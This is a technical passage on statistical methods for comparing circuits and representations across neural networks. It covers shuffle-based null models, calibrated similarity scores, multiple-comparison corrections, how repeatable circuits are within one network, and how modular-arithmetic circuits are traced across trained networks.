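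The other problem is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, which inflates the result in the same way as choosing the best pairing of units. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the 12-layer networks and 3.2 for the 32-layer networks. Scores for neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

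### Shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They keep the first network's activations in order and randomly reorder the second network's, so that the activations for one input line up with those for another. Each network's width and the spread of its activations stay the same, but the correspondence between inputs is gone. They compute the similarity again, repeat this K times and calculate

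p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

If the networks are unrelated, p is below 0.05 at most 5 percent of the time. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. With 200, the smallest possible p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

They also calculate a calibrated score. If s is the real score, c is the threshold that it has to exceed to be significant, and the highest possible score is 1, then

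calibrated score = max[(s − c) / (1 − c), 0]

For example, if s is 0.60 and c is 0.45, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.55, or 0.27. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0.

When the result is the best score over all pairs of layers, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, recomputes all the scores and takes the best one. In simulations with unrelated networks, the uncorrected best score rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128. Calibrating the best score itself corrected this, but calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the best did not.

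The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Prompts for circuit experiments often come from a few templates, and prompts from one template produce similar activations in any network. In that case, the researcher has to restrict the shuffles, for example by exchanging prompts only within a template.

### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. They used 1,024 images with matching text and took the best pair of layers for each pair of models. For each measure, they then calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's ability.

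| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, unbiased version | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures cover only 4 of the vision models. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. The remaining correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 still provide some evidence for global convergence, though it is much weaker than it looked.

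The follow-up *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) disputes the contrast between local and global structure. The neighbour measure ignores exact distances, while CKA and Procrustes depend on them, so the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale. To separate the two differences, the paper adds a measure that covers all the inputs but also ignores exact distances. It links the inputs in each network into a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the least total length, and counts how many links the two trees share.

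Shared links rose with model size much as shared neighbours did, and all 204 pairs scored above chance. You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link when its length differed between the networks. Under a fairly strict setting, the neighbour score fell to 5.8 percent of its original value and the tree score to 5.5 percent. Some decline was inevitable because the weights can only lower the scores. But similarity also rose less clearly with model size, which the weights alone would not necessarily cause. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

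The evidence for the global half of that conclusion is weaker than it seems, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, even when pairs of inputs are each other's nearest neighbours and so share a link. The tree score and the neighbour score therefore overlap by construction, which helps explain why they correlate at 0.97 across the 204 pairs. A score based only on the tree's other links would be a better test.

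Neither study compares circuits, but their results show that a trend in similarity can come largely from network size. This also matters when comparing circuits in models of increasing size.

### Choosing a null model

Shuffling the inputs is one way to build a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists others that are easy to use with neural networks, including randomising all the weights, resetting a single block, rotating the activations and using a partly trained copy. Each null model keeps some features of the real comparison and removes others, so each rules out a different explanation for a high score.

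| Null model | What it keeps | What a score well above it rules out | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Both networks' activations, widths and layers | An accident of width, sample size or search | Both networks saw the same inputs |
| Randomly rotated activations | The information in a layer and its number of coordinates | Any mixture of units would match as well | Units that match but have no effect on the behaviour |
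| Untrained networks | The design and the inputs | Design and inputs alone | Things that training teaches any such network |
| Random subgraphs of equal size | The number of edges | Large circuits overlap by accident | A few busy parts that attract many edges |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | The number of edges at each part | Both circuits have the same busy parts | Parts that the networks use for every task |
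| Circuits for another task | The networks and the circuit-finding method | General-purpose parts, or biases of the method | Steps that the task forces on any network |

A null model that works for one measure may not work for another. Rotating the activations gives a useful baseline for single units, as in Gurnee and colleagues' work on GPT-2 neurons, but not for CKA, because rotation leaves CKA unchanged.

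Random subgraphs are the usual baseline for a circuit in a single network. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this baseline for a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles. A circuit of 6 of the model's 16 heads reached an AUC of 0.953, while 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869 with a standard deviation of 0.125. The circuit was only about 0.7 standard deviations above the average, and several random sets scored above 0.93. Because the random scores varied so widely, the paper recommends reporting the circuit's percentile among them.

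The result also depends on how the researcher draws the random circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built them from random paths between a network's input and output. They then removed four published circuits, one at a time, and compared the damage with that from removing random circuits of the same size. All four removals did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network, but not all four did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the whole network, which could include some of the same edges. Shi and colleagues also varied the size of the random circuits, and larger ones are much harder to beat. The circuit for choosing the right name in GPT-2 small reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges.

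These tests concern one network at a time, but researchers face the same choices when they measure the overlap between two. Suppose two networks have matched parts and 100 possible edges, and each circuit contains 10 of them. Random subgraphs of that size would share 10 × 10/100 = 1 edge on average. Now suppose all the edges in both circuits lead into the same output part, which has only 20 possible incoming edges. Two random choices of 10 from those 20 would share 10 × 10/20 = 5 on average. An overlap of 5 edges, though five times the average for random subgraphs, is therefore evidence only that both circuits lead into the same part.

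Degree-preserving rewiring corrects for this by swapping the ends of edges without changing how many edges enter and leave each part. As with motif counts, the rewired edges should still run from earlier layers to later ones.

A researcher might use a circuit for another task as a baseline, comparing the name-choosing circuit in network A with both the name-choosing circuit and a number-comparing circuit in network B. If both comparisons give the same score, the overlap probably comes from parts that the networks use for every task. The two tasks should have circuits of similar size and prompts of similar length, because a difference in either could lower the score between tasks.

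None of these null models shows whether a task forces all successful networks to agree, as the four-state Markov chain did. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that the similarity of networks' outputs depends on their accuracy. If two classifiers are each right on 95 percent of images, they must give the same answer on at least 90 percent, whatever happens inside them. To check for this, a researcher needs networks known to solve the same task in different ways, such as those Sun and Toneva built to check lists of numbers. A good score should be lower for networks that use different procedures.

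Even a score that beats every null model doesn't establish what a part does. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a common method that labels each SAE feature with the next token most over-represented when the feature is active. The test rejected all 16 artificial features, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real features. But a real feature can pass because it is associated with a token, even if it has no causal role in predicting that token.

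### Why shuffled inputs are a weak test

Shuffling tests only whether two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways, and almost any two networks do, even before training. Suppose a researcher shows 10 bright and 10 dark photographs to two untrained networks. Bright pixels have larger values than dark ones, so each network is likely to produce one set of similar activations for the bright photographs and another for the dark ones. The activations then group the photographs the same way in both networks. A random shuffle preserves this grouping only about once in 92,000 tries, so the match looks highly significant, although neither network has learned anything.

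In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured how much agreement the inputs alone can produce. They made two randomised versions of an image classifier by adding different random noise to its weights. On 20 images, the first layers of these two versions had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the original classifier and a copy fine-tuned on other images had a CKA of only 0.95. Some of the 0.99 may come from using so few images, but that applies to both comparisons.

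Cui and colleagues' correction starts from a table K of similarities between every pair of inputs in a network's activations, and a table K₀ of similarities between the raw images. They subtract the part of K that K₀ predicts,

K − αK₀

where α is the value that makes the remainder as small as possible, and then compare the remainders. This lowered the score for the random networks to 0.43 and that for the real ones to 0.72, which puts them in the expected order. The correction may also remove real agreement if both networks have learned to preserve something already visible in the raw pixels.

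Shuffling did not give a false positive in a related test by Gröger and colleagues. They fed the same random noise to pairs of unrelated random networks, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. This is probably because no two noise inputs are much more alike than any others, so there is little structure for the networks to preserve. Photographs and sentences do have such structure. Cui and colleagues did not run a shuffle test, so how often untrained networks would pass one on ordinary inputs has not been measured.

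Untrained networks are the obvious baseline for chance similarity, but the result depends on how a researcher randomises them. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on the ImageNet photographs with 50 networks trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 images. They counted how many of these 50 pairs had a higher CKA than nearly all pairs of random networks. In the third of eight blocks, all 50 pairs passed this test when the random networks were made by reordering weights, but none passed when they were made by adding heavy noise to weights. The real networks at their starting weights are a more natural baseline, since they show exactly how similar the networks were before training.

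Untrained networks can also be too strict a baseline. For example, some attention heads in the networks of Bali and colleagues may have been more alike before training than after. Training could have replaced that generic similarity with a more specific correspondence between heads. In such cases, each head's best match within its own layer is a fairer baseline. Researchers can then test whether heads exceed it by more in trained networks than in untrained ones.

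### Many comparisons and small effects

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found spots that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan contains many thousands of spots, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for testing all of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights. Several directions in the model's activations had a statistically significant correlation with whether a film review was positive.

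Comparing circuits creates the same problem. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If a researcher tests whether each has a counterpart in another network, and none does, about 7 will pass at the 5 percent level by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues use when they test many edges. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. Because the smallest possible p-value from K shuffles is 1/(K + 1), the researcher would need at least 2,879 shuffles for any head to pass.

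The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its position times 0.05/m, and declares it and all the smaller ones significant. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.039 and 0.2, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four pass. Only the first would pass with Bonferroni. A third option is to record the best score among all heads in each shuffle and require every real match to beat 95 percent of these best scores. This accounts for correlations between heads and needs fewer shuffles than Bonferroni.

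A significant match can still be a poor one. Suppose two circuits each contain 1,000 of 10,000 possible edges and share 130. Random circuits would share 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 9, so an overlap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Yet 87 percent of the edges in each circuit have no counterpart in the other. One way to express the size of the effect is

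(real score − average chance score) / (highest possible score − average chance score)

which is (130 − 100)/(1,000 − 100), or 0.03. The circuits are 3 percent of the way from chance to a complete match. Gröger and colleagues found that this kind of correction removed the false similarity about as well as their own score did. Z-scores, which divide by the standard deviation, worked less well for CKA, because its chance scores are skewed when the layers are wide.

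Their 204 pairs show the same difference between significance and size. Every pair was significant by both CKA and shared neighbours, and most had the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow, so only the sizes of the calibrated scores could show whether larger models were more alike.

### Training runs are the real sample

A p-value from shuffled inputs applies only to the two networks tested. Adding more inputs makes it more precise but gives no information about networks trained from other seeds. A claim that training usually produces a certain circuit is a claim about training runs, so its sample size is the number of independent runs.

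Counting pairs of networks exaggerates this number. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so one unusual network affects nine scores. Suppose the score of a pair is a constant plus a contribution from each of its two networks, and these contributions have variance σ². For N networks, the average over all pairs has variance

4σ²/N

but a researcher who treats the pairs as independent would calculate 4σ²/[N(N − 1)]. With ten networks, the true standard error is three times as large as the calculated one. The researcher should resample networks, not pairs, when estimating the uncertainty.

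The 204 pairs in the studies of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis come from only 29 models. These belong to three language families and five vision families, and models in the same family often share training data. One vision family consists of fine-tuned copies of models in another, so there are fewer than 29 independent training runs. To partly allow for this, You and colleagues test some of their trends at the level of families.

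With few networks, even a perfect result may not be significant. Suppose three trained networks all resemble each other more than three untrained ones do. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six to call "trained", so a test that shuffles these labels can't give a p-value below 0.05. With four networks of each kind, there are 70 ways, and the p-value can be as low as 0.014.

Small samples also make negative results hard to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions that kept some parts at their random starting values, using three seeds for each. The trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on a test of how well single features identify concepts, and in 20 of 30 on a test of causal editing. With three seeds, the remaining comparisons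 could reflect equal performance or too little data. Researchers who match SAE features across networks could use such partly random SAEs as another null model.

### A scoring protocol

The following steps combine these corrections for a comparison of circuits across separately trained networks.

1. Before looking at any scores, define the behaviour, the parts to compare, the sense in which two circuits count as the same, and the measure. State what result would count against a shared circuit.
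2. Train or collect as many independent networks as possible. Keep a fine-tuned copy together with its original as one run. If possible, include networks known to solve the task in a different way.
3. Find the circuit in each network separately, using the same method, settings and prompts. Repeat this within each network to see how well two circuits from one network agree, since this limits the score to expect between networks.
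4. Choose the pairing, layers and any cut-offs on one set of prompts, then calculate the score on another set. Keep prompts from the same template in the same set.
5. List the other explanations for a high score and choose a null model for each. For most circuit comparisons, untrained networks, rewired circuits and circuits for another task are more informative than shuffled inputs.
6. Run the whole analysis on every sample from each null model, including the search for the best pairing and the choice of layer.
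7. Calculate p-values, and correct them for the number of parts, layers and tasks tested.
8. Report the raw score, the average chance score for each null model, and the distance between them as a share of the distance to the highest score that is realistically possible.
9. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling training runs, and show the results for individual networks, since an average can hide two groups that use different circuits.
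10. Intervene on the matched parts in networks that played no role in choosing the match. If the circuit is shared, removing or replacing corresponding parts should change the behaviour in the same way, and by more than the same intervention on randomly chosen parts of similar size.

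## How repeatable a circuit is within one network

Even two circuits found in the same network for the same task can differ, which limits how much overlap to expect between networks. Studies from 2026 report Jaccard indices from 0.04 to 1 for such pairs, depending on the network, the task and what changed between the two searches.

### Changing the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained further to follow instructions. They used EAP-IG, a variant of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over intermediate points. The tasks were choosing the right name, verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt.

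For each model and task, they made 100 new sets of prompts by bootstrapping (drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed). They found a circuit for each set and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits. The error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the whole model gave different answers.

| Model | Greater-than | Choosing a name | Verb agreement |
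|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | not reported | 0.67, error 11% | 1.00, error 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42, error 21% | 0.39, error 66% | 0.66, error 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.33, error 21% | 0.34, error 69% | 0.69, error 75% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for verb agreement meets this threshold. The low figures for Llama on the name task are weak evidence about real circuits, because the circuits' answers differed from the model's on about two-thirds of the prompts.

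The average overlap was higher with new prompts from the same generator (0.79) and with reworded prompts (0.80) than with bootstrapping (0.56). The researchers infer that the mechanism is less sensitive to wording than to sampling noise. However, bootstrapping imitates drawing a fresh set of the same size, so it should give about the same overlap as new prompts. Something else probably differed between the experiments, perhaps the number of prompts. Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for the name task had an error of 66 percent in the bootstrap experiment but 15 percent with new prompts.

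Some of the variation comes from the cut-off used to select the circuit's edges. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For the estimates from edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts removes most of this noise, but the small errors that remain can still change which edges are selected. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and only one of them can be included in the circuit. If both effects have a standard deviation of 1 and the researcher averages over 100 prompts, the weaker edge will be selected about 36 percent of the time.

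### Changing the method

Méloux and colleagues also varied the data, the scoring method and the rules for averaging and pruning all at once, on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Together, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges. They report that seven edges were in more than 80 percent of the circuits, but their list of the most frequent edges has only four above 80 percent and seven above 70 percent.

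These circuits overlapped far more than random ones would. The frequencies of the 50 most common edges add up to about 30, so the circuits had at least 30 edges on average. A set of 330 circuits with 30 random edges each would have used about 8,500 different edges in total. The real circuits varied, but they all drew from the same 1.4 percent of the network's edges.

Very small circuits can make a disagreement look extreme. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings for the name task gave circuits of 6 and 9 edges that shared only one edge, for a Jaccard index of 0.07. A second shared edge would have roughly doubled the index.

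In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that distributes credit for the output backwards through the layers. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, choosing a name and science exam questions. For each task, they selected the top 10 percent of components (attention heads and MLP blocks) on each of 1,000 prompts, then kept those selected on at least half of the prompts.

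In this experiment, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits for different tasks, all found with EAP-IG, had an index of 0.56.

EAP-IG mostly selects MLP blocks, which helps explain this. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks, yet they made up more than 90 percent of the EAP-IG circuits in both Gemma models. If two circuits each contain 23 of the 26 blocks, they share at least 20, so their Jaccard index is at least 20/26, or 0.77, whatever the tasks are. Circuits from two separately trained networks would overlap for the same reason. A circuit-finding method can therefore make overlap misleadingly high as well as misleadingly low.

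### Different edges with the same performance

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether circuits with different edges also behave differently. The researchers used five Pythia models and a copying task, in which the model is given a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must predict the next word. They found the circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tests edges one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. Four sets of prompts each used words from a different frequency band, from rare to very common, and a fifth mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each set, with new prompts each time.

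| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4B, word frequency explains very little of the disagreement between the circuits found for copying rare and common words. Those circuits agree at 0.366, but two searches within one frequency band agree at only 0.385. The gap is small but statistically reliable in all five models.

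The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. On fresh prompts from the same band, their accuracy was 99 to 102 percent of what it was on their own test prompts. This mainly shows that they generalise to similar prompts, so tests on other bands are more informative. In Pythia-1.4B, average accuracy was 0.88 on a circuit's own band and 0.86 on the others. Transfer between bands was asymmetric, however, and circuits found with common words reached only 72 percent on rare words. The paper attributes this to the smaller size of the common-word circuits.

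In the four larger models, a core of edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions did nearly as well as the full circuits. The paper also reports that edges specific to one band help on other bands almost as much as on their own. This result is hard to interpret because, in all five models, the reported gain on a circuit's own band equals the entire accuracy gap between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that single-band edges do almost nothing to close that gap. The researchers may have added all of a circuit's edges outside the common set, in which case the test only repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer.

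The method can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components, and the circuits for the two differed in both their edges and their behaviour.

### Circuits with almost no edges in common

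Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that share as few edges as possible. Their method learns an on/off switch for every edge, favoring circuits that give the right answer with few edges. A second search also penalizes edges used in the first circuit. On the name task in GPT-2, the two searches found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all edges outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit always ranked the right name above the wrong one. They shared 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.041.

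The two circuits shared twice as many edges as expected by chance, even though the search penalised sharing, so some edges seem hard to replace. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance and conclude that the task has no single mechanism.

Repeated searches support the same conclusion. In 20 searches without the penalty, the circuits had 987 edges on average, and 20 edges appeared in every circuit. With the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit. These numbers are higher than chance would produce, because 20 random circuits of this size would almost never all share even one edge. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call them negligible. Requiring an edge to appear every time is also very strict, because an edge found in 90 percent of searches has only a 12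 percent chance of appearing in all 20. A circuit of only the 11 edges found with the penalty gave the right name more than 90 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues also argue that both large circuits are active whenever the network does the task. However, removing the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46 percent, about the level of guessing, although 93 percent of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the network's other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit. Either way, the second circuit can't do the task unaided inside the larger network.

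Learning more than 32,000 switches is a kind of training, so the search may find circuits that solve the task in a way the whole network doesn't. The smallest circuit suggests how this could happen. It has three edges, leading from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head, then to the output, and it gave the right name 86.7 percent of the time. Only the head's value input is connected, so the circuit can't control where the head attends, and the head presumably averages over the whole prompt. The wrong name appears twice in the prompt and the right one once. If the head lowers the score of every name in the prompt, the wrong name's score falls twice as much, leaving the right name with the higher score. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how easily it finds working circuits that the network's training did not create.

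### Several explanations that all pass

Some disagreement would remain even with unlimited data and exact measurements, because several incompatible explanations can meet the same criteria. Such explanations are called non-identifiable. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues checked for this in XOR networks small enough that they could try every candidate explanation.

One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. Its 18 connections form 262,144 possible subsets. The researchers accepted a subset as a circuit if it gave the same answers as the whole network, and 85 passed. They then tried to interpret the neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found 25 interpretations in which the neurons' activations always matched the gates' outputs. The 159 placements of two XOR procedures described earlier came from the opposite strategy, which starts with an algorithm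 and looks for it in the network.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by connections that do nothing, since adding such a connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. Requiring a circuit to have as few parts as possible would exclude circuits with these extra connections, but it could still leave more than one. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the network is correct whenever the total is above 0. Either head alone is a sufficient circuit, and so are both together, so two circuits tie for smallest. Requiring the circuit to reproduce the full score of 2 leaves only the circuit with both heads.

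Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. When they optimised circuits only to predict the right name, the least similar pair had a Jaccard index of 0.064, compared with 0.34 when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. On a task of completing code documentation, the index rose from 0.11 to 0.34. They suggest that the stricter requirement keeps edges that have little to do with the task. It may also exclude circuits that reproduce only part of what the network does for the task.

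### Training the dictionary twice

Circuits made of learned features also vary with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) used to find those features, since only 30 percent of features recurred when Paulo and Belrose changed just the SAE's random seed.

This can have a large effect on comparisons of circuits. If two dictionaries of equal size share 30 percent of their features, the Jaccard index of the two feature lists is 0.3/1.7, or about 0.18. An edge can recur only if the features at both its ends do. If the two features recur independently, 9 percent of the edges recur, and the index for edges is 0.09/1.91, or about 0.05. Two networks with the same features and connections might therefore score only 0.05. Researchers can measure this effect by training at least two dictionaries on each network. Methods that split a network's weights into learned components need the same check if they also start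 from random values.

### How much better methods and coarser units can help

One reply is that much of this variation comes from crude methods. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of it to the way EAP-IG scores edges. Let a₀ to a_K be an edge's activation at evenly spaced points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, and let gₖ be the gradient at point k. EAP-IG's score and that of their own method, CEAP, are

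EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_(K−1)) / K

CEAP: Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, whereas CEAP weights each one by how much the activation changes at that step. Suppose an edge's activation grows as 4t² while t goes from 0 to 1. The output rises by the same amount as the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant, so patching this edge changes the output by 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so EAP-IG scores the edge 4 × 0.5 = 2. CEAP, with small enough steps, gives the correct value of 1. An edge that changes the output steadily by 1.5 scores 1.5 with both methods, so EAP-IG ranks the two edges in the wrong order.

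Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits each set produced in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. Combining searches can also help; in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping the edges that most searches found raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

Better scoring did not make circuits for differently worded prompts agree. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for reworded prompts. Méloux and colleagues may have mixed several wordings in each set of prompts, which would average out the differences. Wu and colleagues conclude that different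 templates activate different circuits, but their evidence is mainly about edges and edge scores. Testing each template's circuit on the other templates would show whether the circuits also work differently. Until then, researchers who compare networks should use the same templates in the same proportions for each network.

Coarser units are much more repeatable but less informative. Li and Subramani measured how much of a single prompt's circuit was also in the whole task's circuit. They also compared how much performance on a task fell when they removed its own circuit and when they removed another task's.

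| Units and method | Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs across the task | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The coarse circuits recur largely because they contain parts that the model uses for everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Using SAE features barely helped in Gemma 2 2B, where they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more repeatable. Two networks with matching coarse circuits may therefore share only general-purpose parts.

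### Reporting overlap within and between networks

A comparison of networks A and B should therefore report the average overlap between repeated searches in A, between repeated searches in B, and between A's circuits and B's. All the searches should vary the prompts in the same way. If unrelated circuits score 0.05, repeated searches in either network score 0.45, and circuits from different networks score 0.25, then the overlap between networks is halfway between chance and the best agreement the method can be expected to show.

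To score the overlap between networks, the researcher first has to match the parts of A with those of B, and mistakes in the matching lower the score. To estimate this loss, the researcher can shuffle the numbering of the neurons and heads in a copy of A and match the copy with the original. This gives only a lower limit on the loss, because exact copies are easier to match than separately trained networks.

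Circuits in two networks may also perform the same function even when their edge lists differ. To test this, a researcher can match the networks' parts, keep only the edges in B that correspond to A's circuit, and compare their accuracy with that of a circuit found in B itself. The test has to cut individual edges, because keeping all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, as many studies do, can make a poor circuit look good. In Pythia-1.4B, this more lenient test raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points.

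## Circuits traced in several networks

The most direct way to tell whether networks share a circuit is to work out a mechanism in one and look for it in the others. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for small networks that do arithmetic, because they understand the task completely and can train hundreds of these networks. In language models, they have mostly looked for simpler mechanisms, such as heads that attend to the previous token.

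### Adding on a clock face

Clock addition is modular addition with numbers that wrap round at p = 12, but p can be any whole number. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. The network gives each number a an angle of w·a on a circle, where w is 360k/p degrees and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. It then adds the two angles. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it has to combine them as follows:

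cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

On an ordinary clock (p = 12, k = 1), 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The formulas give their sum a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the point at 30 degrees, where 1 is. The network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its two neighbours and −1 for 7, on the opposite side of the clock.

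As p grows, the best wrong answer's score gets closer to the right answer's. For p = 59, the best wrong answer scores 0.994 on a single circle, whatever the frequency, while the right answer scores 1. Networks avoid such near-ties by adding the scores from several circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in one network. Adding the clock scores for these three frequencies gives the right answer a total of 3 and no wrong answer more than 1.94, because numbers close together on one circle are further apart on another.

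### One method for many groups

Chughtai and colleagues showed that adding angles is a special case of a method that works for any finite group. A group is a set of operations you can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. The method represents each operation by a matrix, so multiplying two matrices corresponds to carrying out one operation after the other. To score a candidate answer c, the network multiplies their product by the matrix that undoes c and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

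For shuffles, one can use 5 × 5 matrices with a 1 in row j and column i if the shuffle moves object i to place j. The trace then counts the objects that are back in their original places after undoing c. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. For clock addition, the trace is twice the score given above.

Each group has a fixed list of basic families of matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any set of them that distinguishes the answers. In clock addition, each frequency is one family. For shuffles of five objects, the simplest useful family is the "sign", a single number that is 1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The sign rules out only half of the 120 answers. The "standard" family, the 5 × 5 matrices with a constant part removed, can identify the answer by itself.

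Chughtai and colleagues tested the method on seven groups: two of modular addition, two of rotations and reflections of a polygon, and three of permutations. They trained an MLP and a transformer on each group with four random seeds, 56 networks in total. They measured how much of the weights and activations lay in the directions the method predicts, and what happened when they removed those directions.

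The most closely studied network learned to combine shuffles of five objects. The sign and standard families accounted for nearly all the variance in its input weights and 85 percent of the variance in its output scores. Removing the matrix product for the standard family from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Keeping only the predicted part of the output scores lowered the loss by 70 percent.

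The informative results are that so few of these families are enough, and that removing those few ruins performance. Finding the families in a network is unsurprising by itself, because any list of 120 numbers is some combination of them.

The method fit networks trained on clock addition less completely than those trained on shuffles. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only the terms that the method uses, the average loss fell in networks trained on shuffles of five or six objects. In the MLPs trained on clock addition, it rose several hundredfold, for example from 0.00002 to 0.007 with p = 113, and in the transformers it rose much more. These losses are still far below the 4.7 expected from random guessing, so the method explains most of what the networks do, but the networks also seem to use something else.

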